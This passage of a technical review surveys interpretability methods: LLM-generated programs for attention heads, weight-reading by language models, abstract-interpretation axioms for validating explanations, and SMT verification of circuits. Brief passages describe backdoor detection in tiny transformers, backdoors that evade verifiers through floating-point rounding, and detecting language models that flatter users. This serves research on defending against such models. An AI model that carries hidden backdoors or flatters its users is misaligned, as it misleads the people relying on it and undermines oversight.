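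6. Try the functions written for all the other heads as well, and assign each head the one that fits it best.

The whole library took fewer than 4,000 candidate functions and cost about $150.

The score is intersection over union, which is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at every entry, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a token's real weights on three positions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the function puts all the weight on the first, the score is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.54. Since each row of weights adds up to 1, a score of 0.70 means the function puts about 82% of the attention in the right place. Some of this agreement is automatic, because in a model that reads from left to right the first token can attend only to itself.

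The last step of the procedure made a large difference:

| | Heads best fitted by another head's function | Mean score, own function | Mean score, best function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95.8% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 99.9% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In TinyLlama, then, the language model seldom worked out what a head was doing from that head's own data. Most of the fit came from testing a large library of functions on every head. Choosing the best of hundreds of functions tends to overstate the winner's score, unless the final score comes from sentences that weren't used to choose it. Hayes and colleagues call their test sentences held-out but do not describe a separate set for making this choice.

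The paper also gives conflicting figures for the overall fit. The abstract reports a median score of up to 70%, from fewer than 1,000 programs. The main text reports means of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, and an appendix reports the lower means in the table above. The main text also counts 1,664 programs, one per head, so the abstract may be counting only the distinct programs still in use after the last step. By any of these figures, the programs reproduce much of the attention in the three models that read from left to right. The fit is considerably worse for BERT, which attends in both directions. No model is fully covered, and many heads score below 60%.

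### Putting the programs into the model

Even when a function scores well on matching attention weights, the remaining differences may harm the model's predictions. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the real attention weights with the functions' outputs while the model ran, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. With 25% of the heads replaced, they report an average increase "as low as" 16%, equivalent to adding about 0.15 to the loss.

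Whether 16% is small depends on how much those heads matter to the model's performance. GPT-2 and Llama did worse when the researchers silenced the heads than when they replaced them with programs, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, silencing and replacing had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been silenced or replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced are mostly attention sinks, which send nearly all their attention to the first token and contribute little. The short function above fits an attention sink well, but the model could also work without the head.

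The same problem affects their results on six question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy held up with 30% to 40% of the heads replaced, which Hayes and colleagues take as a sign that the programs almost completely capture what these heads do. But silencing the heads instead gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were silenced in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which would hide small differences. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence that the programs carry information the models use.

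Another control gave each head a program from the wrong category, for example a grammatical program where a first-token program fitted best. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. The wrong programs did far more damage than silencing the heads, presumably because they made nearly idle heads copy information from tokens they normally ignore. This shows that the choice of program matters, but silencing is the fairer comparison. The categories also overlapped more than the researchers' own check allowed.

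### What a matched attention pattern leaves out

The Python functions describe where a head attends but not what it copies, which depends on its output-value matrix. Two heads might both attend to the previous token, with one copying the token's identity for an induction circuit and the other copying whether it is a name. The same function would score 1.0 on both. In a D-RASP program, the function would supply the selector but not the variable that the head averages, or the effect of that average on the prediction. The functions don't describe the MLPs either.

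The functions also don't show how the model arrives at the pattern. A real head computes its attention from the residual stream, while a function computes it from the text. A function that uses a grammar library to find the subject of a sentence can match a head that attends to subjects, but researchers would still have to find out how the model's earlier layers identify the subject. If an experimenter changed the feature that marks the subject inside the model, the real head might attend to a different token, but the function would return the same attention pattern.

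This method begins with activation inspection, because the prompts consist of attention weights from sample sentences. It adds a description that anyone can run on a new sentence. The published scores cover only TinyStories, and a program that fits simple stories well could fail on legal text or code. Hayes and colleagues also don't report a case in which a program revealed something about a head that wasn't visible in its attention maps.

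### Rules for single components

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) objects to trained explainers because their users must then understand a second model. The objection applies less to a Python function, which people can read and score without trusting the system that wrote it. Oskin's own method requires no training. It describes individual neurons and attention-head channels in a transformer by listing what activates each one and which tokens it promotes. For example, a neuron in layer 10 fires on "to" and "could" and promotes "make", "raise" and "ask". Such a description is close to a rule in a program or a Neuron statement in TLang.

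To find the rules behind a prediction, Oskin adds up how much each component raises or lowers the predicted token's score. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 2, a thousand others contribute 0.01 each, and another thousand contribute −0.01 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net total is 5 and the two large components account for all of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 25, and reaching 90% of it takes 1,752 components. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size with 46,080 components, the median number needed to reach 90% was 53 with signs included and 23,971 with signs ignored.

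Cancellation makes a small count likely, so Oskin also tested the components by removing them. Removing the 13 largest contributors was typically enough to change the prediction. A separate search found sets of about eight components that could produce the prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. Across 115 predictions, random sets of eight never did. But the search uses the known answer at every step, and the model runs normally on the rest of the sequence, so these sets are not programs that predict what the model will do next. The sets are also not unique, since starting the search from a different place gave a set with no components in common with the first in a fifth of cases.

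The evidence for the individual rules is clearer for their outputs than for their inputs. Oskin named the output of 48% of components from the predictions they contributed to, and the share of a prediction credited to a component correlated at 0.60 with the damage from deleting it. For inputs, using the weights to identify a neuron's eight strongest tokens gave correct results 59% of the time, compared with under 2% by chance. But about three-quarters of what drives a neuron corresponds to no category of tokens, so the rule's condition is often missing.

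Oskin also wrote new rules into a trained model. Installing an association in one spare neuron moved the desired token from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss on other text by 0.25%. A two-step version used an attention head to mark a token and a neuron two layers later to detect the mark, so the edit took effect only if that token had appeared earlier. These rules had to work alongside the model's existing computations, whereas TLang's compiler writes similar rules into an empty network.

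A short description doesn't always mean that a model has learned something orderly. In one of Oskin's failed training runs, a single component accounted for a typical prediction, but the model performed poorly. Another of the paper's experiments uses a transformer whose neurons apply fuzzy set operations to two inputs, as a form of explicit logic. At positions with two competing tokens, the winning token needed a median of 39 components in this model and 74 in the ordinary one, but the lower count alone doesn't show that the logic is easier to follow.

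### Giving a language model the weights as text

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a language model could read another network's weights directly. Given the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. They use the term "weight-space programming" for reading and writing weights directly, without training.

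In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) thinks a good human researcher could do the same. The prompt labelled the network's input channels with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each first-layer weight corresponded to a known square of the game's grid. Goedecke used three lines of Python to turn these weights into heat maps from which a person could recognise several of the games. The labels provided some of the information that variable names provide in Craft, so the result doesn't show that Astra could find the variables without labels.

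Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed most of these labels. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave every weight to Claude Opus 5.5 as text. Claude had no tools and did not know the dataset or the classes. Ahmed asked it either to name the dataset or to describe the images and classes.

| Network | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
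|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 with the outputs renumbered | CIFAR-10 in its usual order | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 with the weights scrambled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Photos of fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

Claude's arithmetic was mostly accurate. It estimated about three training updates for some networks that Ahmed had stopped after three. The training software starts certain running averages at 1 and keeps 90% of the old value at each update, so values near 0.9³, or 0.729, suggest three updates. Claude also found that the Japanese-character network had learned from greyscale images, although the prompt described them as colour.

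In the renumbered network, Ahmed moved CIFAR-10's vehicles from their usual outputs, 0, 1, 8 and 9, to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order and so labelled them as animals. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In the satellite network, it linked a green feature to the output for trees but called that output "frog". Claude had not traced each output back to the pixels, which would have let it identify the classes without relying on the usual order.

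Claude's answers suggest that it examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. In one case it used 10 of 78 hidden units to argue that the evidence for a class was strongest at the top of the image, but across all 78 the evidence peaked in the second row. Ahmed did not ask Claude to compute the network's output for a given image, which would have tested tracing directly. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. The experiment did not involve Astra, so it doesn't refute Takehi and colleagues' results.

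A specially trained model had similar trouble with longer calculations. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. When it had to compute a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the same as ignoring the block's weights. It reached 99% on new networks when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the remaining steps. The code already contained the structure of the calculation, so the language model didn't have to discover it.

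For their best-known result, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, by changing its weights. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) explains that the original model hit its length limit on 93% of the problems, usually because it kept repeating itself. The edit made this less common. Barry matched it with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Astra had found a real fault, but neither edit required an explanation of how Qwen does mathematics.

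In one of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, as Ahmed summarises it, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models flattered its users, but it could after looking at their attention patterns. Weights have an advantage over activations such as these when nobody knows which input to try. Kabra and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about defects in tiny transformers, then tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Its training included no backdoors and it was given no triggers, yet in 93% of comparisons it rated a model with the main type of backdoor as more suspicious than a clean one. At a setting that caught 94% of these backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean models. Kabra and colleagues think it detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism, and it does not produce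 a program that someone could check.

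## Abstract interpretation as a test of explanations

Most of the extracted programs described so far received a single score for how well they matched a model's predictions or a head's attention weights. But a claim to know a network's algorithm includes a claim about each step. Abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, suggests a way to test those claims separately.

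### Safe answers and useful ones

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. The sign analysis in the first section and Tracr's list of the values each variable can take are simple examples. Such an analysis describes sets of values, for example with intervals. An abstraction function α turns a set of concrete values into a description, and a concretisation function γ turns a description into the set of all values that fit it. If α summarises the set {0.2, 0.7} as the interval [0.2, 0.7], γ returns every number from 0.2 to 0.7.

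An analysis is sound if it never leaves out a value that can occur. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives this condition for α and γ, and Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives it for an operation f and its interval version, written here as f#:

```
S ⊆ γ(α(S))           for every set S of concrete values
f(x) ∈ f#([l, u])     for every x from l to u
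```

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x − x), which is always 0. To subtract one interval from another, we take the smallest and largest possible differences:

```
x              [0, 1]
x - x          [0 - 1, 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]
ReLU(x - x)    [0, 1]
```

The result is safe because it includes the true value, and it proves the output never exceeds 2. It can't prove the output stays below 0.5, although that is also true. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean the network has a fault.

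The analysis is coarse because it keeps a separate range for each quantity, as if one copy of x could be 0 while the other is 1. The same problem arises in comparing two networks, which is the subject of *ReluDiff* (2020). For x between −1 and 1, the functions 2.1x and 2x differ by at most 0.1, but subtracting their intervals gives a range from −4.1 to 4.1.

Richer descriptions can avoid this. A zonotope, for instance, writes x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Both copies of x share e, so x − x is exactly 0. Zonotopes take more computation, and a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative still requires an approximation.

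Interval bounds can also be too loose when a network gives the same output for different inputs. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the smallest box around such inputs contains a smaller box whose interval bounds still include the shared output. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so it is 1 at both −1 and 1. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so interval addition gives a range from 0 to 1, which includes the shared output of 1 even though the true maximum is 0.5.

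The coarseness of the bounds depends on the network as well as the function it computes. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded domain, there is a network whose interval bounds come as close as desired to the function's true range. They also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient procedure can construct such networks in general.

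### From bounding outputs to judging explanations

Researchers mostly use abstract interpretation to bound a network's outputs. They might take every image that differs from one photo by a small change in brightness, represent them all as a single box, and pass the box through the network. If every output in the resulting range gives the same label, the network is robust around that photo. This check covers infinitely many images, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises what is in the photo.

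Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrowed α and γ for a different purpose, to judge whether a human explanation approximates what a network computes. They divide the network into components that run one after another, and the explanation into the same number of steps:

```
input ----t1---> activations ----t2---> activations ----t3---> answer
  |                   |                      |                   |
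  α0                  α1                     α2                  α3
  v                   v                      v                   v
symbols --h1---> symbols --------h2---> symbols --------h3---> answer
```

Each α reads symbols from activations, much as a probe does, and each γ turns symbols back into activations. Researchers must supply these functions along with the explanation. Unlike in standard abstract interpretation, γ returns one typical vector instead of the set of all vectors that fit the symbols, and the two sides only have to agree with high probability on inputs from a stated distribution D. Palumbo and colleagues consider agreement on every input too strict in practice.

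### The four axioms

In the paper's notation, d_t[i] is the network's component i and d_h[i] is the corresponding step of the explanation. The first i components together are d_t[:i+1], and the remaining ones are d_t[i+1:]. The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right runs first. Each axiom must hold for every i:

```
Axiom 1, ε-Prefix Equivalence
  Pr[ α_i ∘ d_t[:i+1](x) = d_h[:i+1] ∘ α_0(x) ]  ≥  1 - ε

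Axiom 2, ε-Component Equivalence
  Pr[ α_i ∘ d_t[:i+1](x) = d_h[i] ∘ α_{i-1} ∘ d_t[:i](x) ]  ≥  1 - ε

Axiom 3, ε-Prefix Replaceability
  Pr[ t(x) = d_t[i+1:] ∘ γ_i ∘ d_h[:i+1] ∘ α_0(x) ]  ≥  1 - ε

Axiom 4, ε-Component Replaceability
  Pr[ t(x) = d_t[i+1:] ∘ γ_i ∘ d_h[i] ∘ α_{i-1} ∘ d_t[:i](x) ]  ≥  1 - ε
```

- Prefix equivalence compares the two sides after i steps, with each starting from the input. The symbols that α reads from the network must equal those that the explanation has computed by itself.
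- Component equivalence tests one step alone. The explanation's step i receives symbols read from the network's own activations, so mistakes in its earlier steps don't count.
- Prefix replaceability puts the explanation's result back into the network. The explanation runs for i steps, γ converts its symbols into activations, and the network finishes the calculation. The answer must be the network's usual answer.
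- Component replaceability does the same for a single step, while the network runs normally before and after it.

Small errors can accumulate, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, Palumbo and colleagues' bound allows the first ten steps together to be wrong on up to 10%, and after 100 steps it guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, all 100 steps would be right on only about 37% of inputs. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound only by assuming that γ exactly reverses α and that every component of the network is invertible.

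### A transformer that tries every assignment

The first case study concerns 2-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem that Pan and colleagues' solver handled. In 2-SAT, each clause has only two parts, as in (x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2). Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with ten clauses and up to five variables each. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

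Attention maps suggested what the first layer does. The second variable in each clause attends mainly to itself and the first, so the layer seems to collect the formula into clauses. Attention maps for the second layer were no help, and the researchers warn against reading much into them. Instead they found that only 34 of the layer's 512 MLP neurons matter to the answer, and that each makes "satisfiable" more likely. The neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so the network can test them all:

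```
clauses = parse(formula)
bits    = [condition(clauses) for each of the 34 neurons]
answer  = any(bits)
```

The researchers wrote the neurons' conditions in two ways. The simpler version uses only "or". In this version, neuron 10 is active if the formula is true under TFFFF, TFTFF or TTFFF, where the letters give the values of x0 to x4. The other version comes from small decision trees and can also use "and" and "not". Its condition for neuron 29 is that FTTFF satisfies the formula but FFFFT and TTTTT do not.

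To turn a layer's output into clauses, α compares the vector at each clause with a typical vector for every possible clause and picks the closest. For the neurons, it records whether each activation exceeds 0.5. Palumbo and colleagues then counted how often each axiom's equation failed on test formulas. They report the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion:

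| Axiom | Parser | Neurons, trees | Neurons, "or" only | Answer, trees | Answer, "or" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.0128 | 0.00290 |
| 2. Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.00433 | 0.00433 |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00290 | 0.0128 | 0.00290 |
| 4. Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00290 | 0.00433 | 0.00433 |

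The parser never read a clause wrongly, but substituting it for the first layer still changed up to 4.2% of answers. The typical vectors that γ supplies therefore lack something the second layer uses. The equivalence errors for the neurons look large partly because all 34 bits must match. If the neurons' errors were independent, 0.182 would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron. Since one ε must cover every step and every axiom, ε for the whole explanation is 0.182 with trees and 0.309 with "or" only.

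Some of these figures depend on choices the researchers made. They count "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same clause, and without that rule the parser's equivalence error rises to 0.849. When a neuron's condition holds, γ sets its activation to 2, well above α's threshold of 0.5. Without this amplification, substituting the explanation changed the network's answer on up to 24.9% of formulas with trees and 13.5% with "or" only.

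Palumbo and colleagues tested whether the prefix axioms were necessary by replacing 1% of the parser's clauses in the explanation with random ones. The component errors for the two later steps did not change, because those tests take their input from the network. The prefix equivalence error rose from 0.182 to 0.212 for the neurons and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the answer.

### Right answers from the wrong steps

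The "or" version predicts the neurons less well than the trees do, but it matches the network's answers better because its published conditions together include all 32 assignments. It therefore solves every formula in five variables correctly and can differ from the network only where the network is wrong. Any other correct solver would get the same 0.00290 for its final answers, including the textbook method for 2-SAT, which follows chains of implications between variables instead of trying assignments.

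The tree version is an imperfect solver. Each of its conditions requires some assignment other than TFTFF and TTTFT to satisfy the formula, so it wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" whenever one of those two is the only solution. A researcher who judged the two versions by their answers alone would choose the "or" version, even though it describes the neurons less well.

Even the axioms can't distinguish two explanations if α and γ can be any functions. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that computes 1/x at an intermediate step where the explanation has x. If α takes reciprocals, the explanation passes perfectly, but it fails if α has to be linear, because the points (x, 1/x) don't lie on a straight line. An α that does much of the calculation itself is like a powerful probe, which may compute a property instead of finding it in the activations.

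Causal scrubbing and the related method of causal abstraction also can't distinguish the two explanations in this example. Two further axioms would require a compiler to turn the explanation into a network with exactly the same weights, or at least the same architecture. Palumbo and colleagues leave these axioms for future work.

### Modular addition

In the second case study, Palumbo and colleagues re-examined a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had published in 2023. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the published explanation, it works in three steps:

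1. Represent a and b by their sines and cosines at five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) using the usual trigonometric identities.
3. For each possible answer c, add up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, and choose the c with the largest total.

Dividing 100 + 20 by 113 leaves a remainder of 7. With c = 7, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1, for a total of 5. Every other value of c gives a smaller total.

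The original evidence for this explanation resembled Axioms 2 and 4, which test steps separately. Palumbo and colleagues added the prefix tests, using linear maps for α and γ that were learned from data. They obtained an ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to no mismatches in about 8,900 test pairs.

However, the axioms compare discrete values, and sines and cosines are continuous. Palumbo and colleagues rounded the first step's values to three decimal places. They counted two states in the second step as equal if both had the same effects on the rest of the network and on the rest of the explanation. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, Axioms 1 and 2 failed on every test pair. The second step's perfect score therefore depends on defining equality by later effects, so it is little stronger than a test of outputs. They acknowledge that the explanation doesn't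 fully capture the network's internal values.

### Circuits with missing details

The axioms extend from a chain of components to a graph. But if two components carry the same information, a mistake in the explanation of one may have no visible effect, because the other compensates for it. The experimenter would have to replace both at once to detect the mistake, and checking every combination takes too long.

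Palumbo and colleagues also outline how to test the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, but they do not carry out the full test because the published account leaves out too much. It doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job, or settle whether the signal from the S-inhibition heads represents a token, a position or both. Rousell had to specify similar details to write the task in TLang, and the axioms could be used to check such choices against the trained model.

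### Sampled errors are not sound bounds

The values of ε are only estimates from a sample. When n test inputs produce no mismatch, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so 0.0000374 corresponds to no mismatches in 80,000 formulas. The procedure gives a limit below the true error rate in up to 5% of repeated samples, and the limit applies only to formulas generated in the same way.

A parser with a low error rate can also fail on many formulas. There are more than 10^19 ways to write ten clauses with five variables. If the sampled formulas were spread evenly over these, an error rate of 0.0000374 would mean that the parser fails on hundreds of trillions of them. The modular-addition model has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher could test them all.

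One analysis in the 2-SAT study covers every formula. The model makes its prediction at the colon that ends each formula. Palumbo and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest attention scores that the first layer's weights allow at the colon. By combining these extremes, they showed that each of the 41 tokens receives between 0.0209 and 0.0285 of the colon's attention, close to the 0.0244 of a uniform average. This bound applies only to the head's attention and doesn't establish that the whole explanation is right.

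### An intermediate representation for the analysis itself

Computing sound bounds on larger networks requires efficient software. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler built for this purpose, called Neuton. Neuton's IR represents the calculation of bounds, not the algorithm a network has learned.

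Researchers usually define an abstract interpreter one neuron at a time, but fast code has to process whole layers as arrays of numbers. Translating the definition into array code can introduce mistakes that produce no error message. Suppose a program multiplies the list (1, 10) element by element with a table whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4). Applying the list across each row gives the rows (1, 20) and (3, 40), while applying it down each column gives (1, 2) and (30, 40). Both versions run, and only the neuron-level definition determines which is right.

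Neuton's IR therefore records each value's type, its stored shape, and how often each dimension must repeat. The compiler uses this information to insert the missing repetitions and sums. When the definition loops over neurons, the IR keeps a stack of records so that the compiler later adds up the right dimension. The compiler also replaces common sequences of steps with faster ones, such as a single matrix multiplication. Singh and colleagues prove that the compiled code gives every neuron the same bounds as the original definition.

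The evaluation of Neuton covered eight analyses on 32 networks, including classifiers of handwritten digits and small photos. Each analysis took 11 to 67 lines to define. Plain intervals averaged 23% on the evaluation's measure of precision, while DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by a linear expression in other neurons, averaged 74%. Neuton ran DeepPoly at 0.73 times the speed of the fastest hand-written library, but faster than the other two. Without the rewriting and a special format for arrays with few entries, the compiled analyses took about 30 times as long on average.

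### Verification as a programming-language problem

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) argues that better algorithms won't be enough to make verification trustworthy. Most verifiers read the network in ONNX and the property to prove in VNN-LIB, and neither format has a formally defined meaning. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The formats also can't express properties of hidden neurons or properties that compare several networks, so they can't express a claim about an intermediate step, such as Axiom 1.

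What a verifier proves can differ from what people want to know in two ways. First, the numbers a verifier checks don't always correspond to real-world quantities. If a program encodes No as 0 and Yes as 1, a verifier will usually check the whole range from 0 to 1, including meaningless values like 0.97. Second, the verified network can differ from the one that runs, because many proofs assume exact real numbers but computers round. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 is 1, while 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) is 0. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found inputs that violate a verified property because of such rounding, and others who built backdoors that a verifier misses if it doesn't account for rounding.

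Their ideal is a single language with dependent types, which are types that can refer to values. An ordinary type might specify that a function takes a list of numbers, while a dependent type can specify that it takes exactly 784 numbers between 0 and 1, or that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. A program with that type includes a proof that it meets the specification, and the type-checker checks the proof. If the type requires true real arithmetic, the checker rejects an implementation that rounds. The first gap remains, but the conversions between meanings and numbers become explicit parts of the program, and someone has to prove them correct.

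Cordeiro and colleagues don't expect such a language soon. Training software is already well established, developers would have to verify or replace its libraries, and checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult. In the short term, they propose keeping an expressive language for specifications and connecting it to existing tools through formal interfaces. Each tool would have precisely specified guarantees and, ideally, produce a proof that a separate program can check.

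## Proving with a solver that a circuit and a program agree

Palumbo and colleagues used a sample of formulas to estimate how often their explanation fails. For a small enough domain, researchers can use a solver to check whether an explanation ever fails. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula whose unknowns are true-or-false values or numbers, and searches for values that make the formula true. It returns "satisfiable" with the values it found, "unsatisfiable" if there are none, or "unknown" if it can't decide.

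To compare a circuit with a program, researchers write a formula that is true exactly when the two disagree on an input. A solver then checks whether any input in the domain satisfies the formula. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the circuit and the program agree on the whole domain.

### Two tokens and a quotation mark

Suppose a circuit reads two tokens, each either a quotation mark (1) or something else (0), and decides whether a string is still open. It computes

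```
h = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
s = x1 + x2 - 2h - 0.5
```

and answers "open" if s is positive. A researcher who has tried it only on inputs with at most one quotation mark proposes the program "open if there is any quotation mark". The formula requires all of these conditions together:

```
domain        (x1 = 0 or x1 = 1) and (x2 = 0 or x2 = 1)
ReLU          a = x1 + x2 - 1
              (a >= 0 and h = a) or (a < 0 and h = 0)
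score         s = x1 + x2 - 2h - 0.5
circuit       c is true exactly when s > 0
program       p is true exactly when x1 = 1 or x2 = 1
disagreement  c and p differ
```

The solver can treat the two branches of the ReLU separately. If a is negative, both tokens are 0 and s is −0.5, so neither answer is "open". Otherwise s simplifies to 1.5 − (x1 + x2). With one quotation mark, s is 0.5 and both answers are "open". With two, s is −0.5, so the circuit's answer is "closed" but the program's is "open". The solver therefore returns x1 = 1, x2 = 1.

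If the researcher changes the program to "open if exactly one token is a quotation mark", the solver finds no disagreement in any branch. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that the circuit and the program agree on all four inputs, though the proof doesn't cover inputs of three tokens.

### Operators that a solver can encode

The example uses only sums, comparisons and choices between cases, which solvers handle well. An ordinary transformer also has exponentials in its softmax, a division by a square root in layer normalisation, and often a smoothly curved function called GELU in its MLPs. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, trained models with three substitutes:

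- Sparsemax replaces softmax. It subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to 0, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.
- LeakyReLU replaces GELU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant.
- Signed L1 BandNorm replaces layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean, then keeps the total of the positive entries and the total of the negative entries within set limits. With an upper limit of 2, it turns (3, 1, −4) into (2, 0, −2), before applying learned constants.

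Attention is still difficult to encode. Multiplying an unknown by a fixed weight is linear, but attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which depend on the input. These products of unknowns require nonlinear arithmetic, which is much harder for solvers.

The substitutes also make language models somewhat worse. A model the size of GPT-2 Small with all three substitutes had a prediction loss of 3.33 on a collection of web texts, compared with 3.13 for an ordinary model trained the same way. BandNorm alone added 0.18 to the loss. Somani acknowledges that removing normalisation from a trained model, as Baroni and colleagues did, worsens it less.

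### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's properties concern a circuit's decision, d, which is whichever of a few candidate tokens scores highest. In the quote task, only the two closing quotation marks are candidates, so a third token could have a higher score without affecting the result. With C for the circuit, D for the domain and P for the program, the properties are:

```
Functional equivalence
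  for every x in D:          d(C, x) = P(x)

Invariance
  for every x, x' in D:      if R(x, x') then d(C, x) = d(C, x')

Edge necessity
  for every edge e in C,
  there is an x in D with:   d(C, x) ≠ d(C without e, x)

Final-residual robustness
  for every x in D and every η with entries between -ε and ε:
                             G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x))
```

R relates inputs whose differences shouldn't matter to the task. In the two-token example, R could relate inputs with the same tokens in a different order, and the circuit would pass.

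To show that an edge is necessary, we want the formula to be satisfiable, because a solution is an input on which the edge matters. If we remove h from the score in the example, the circuit outputs "open" for two quotation marks, so the edge from h to the score is necessary.

In the robustness property, r(x) is the residual stream after the circuit's last component, and G makes the decision from it. If s were the whole stream in the example, it would always equal 0.5 or −0.5, so any disturbance smaller than 0.5 would leave the decision unchanged, while one of 0.6 could reverse it. There are infinitely many possible disturbances, so testing them one by one could not establish the property.

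Somani tested the method on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One task was to choose the right closing quotation mark, and the other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task's domain had 128 sequences. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit six, and the verifier proved all four properties for both.

Because 128 inputs are few enough to run directly, Somani ran them to check that the formulas matched the code. Somani therefore treats functional equivalence as a sanity check and considers the solver more useful for the other properties, especially robustness. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so the rounding problem that Cordeiro and colleagues describe also applies here.

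The robustness proofs for models with BandNorm also require that no disturbance within the limit switches a branch of the normalisation. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown". In one retrained model, half of each domain was too close to such a switch, although tests found no disturbance that changed a decision. A model without normalisation avoided this problem.

### A GPT-2-sized model rebuilt for the proof

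When the paper first appeared in May 2026, Somani had trained models the size of GPT-2 Small with the substitutes but could not verify their circuits because the formulas were too large. The revised version of July 2026 describes an attempt to extract circuits that would pass an exact test on reserved prompts, which stopped when the quote circuit failed on one prompt.

Somani then replaced the query-key calculation of an attention head with a written rule based on token identities and positions. Experiments on small models had shown that further training could make such a rule irrelevant or move its function to another head. In the larger model, Somani therefore trained only that head's output-value weights and froze all the others. Because nothing outside those weights changed, the training can't have created a new route around the rule, though a route that already existed could remain.

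The resulting quote circuit has three edges, and Somani verified all four properties over 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Each prompt was fixed, so the verifier could determine every branch in advance and only had to do exact arithmetic, with no search by the solver.

Checking robustness also took only a short calculation. Suppose the two closing marks' scores differ by 2, and the output stage computes that difference from two stream entries with weights of 3 and −1. Changing each entry by up to ε can change the difference by at most (3 + 1)ε, so the decision stays the same for any ε below 0.5.

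This result applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. The 1,280 prompts include those used to develop the circuit, and Somani makes no claim about other prompts.

### Template programs and surrogates

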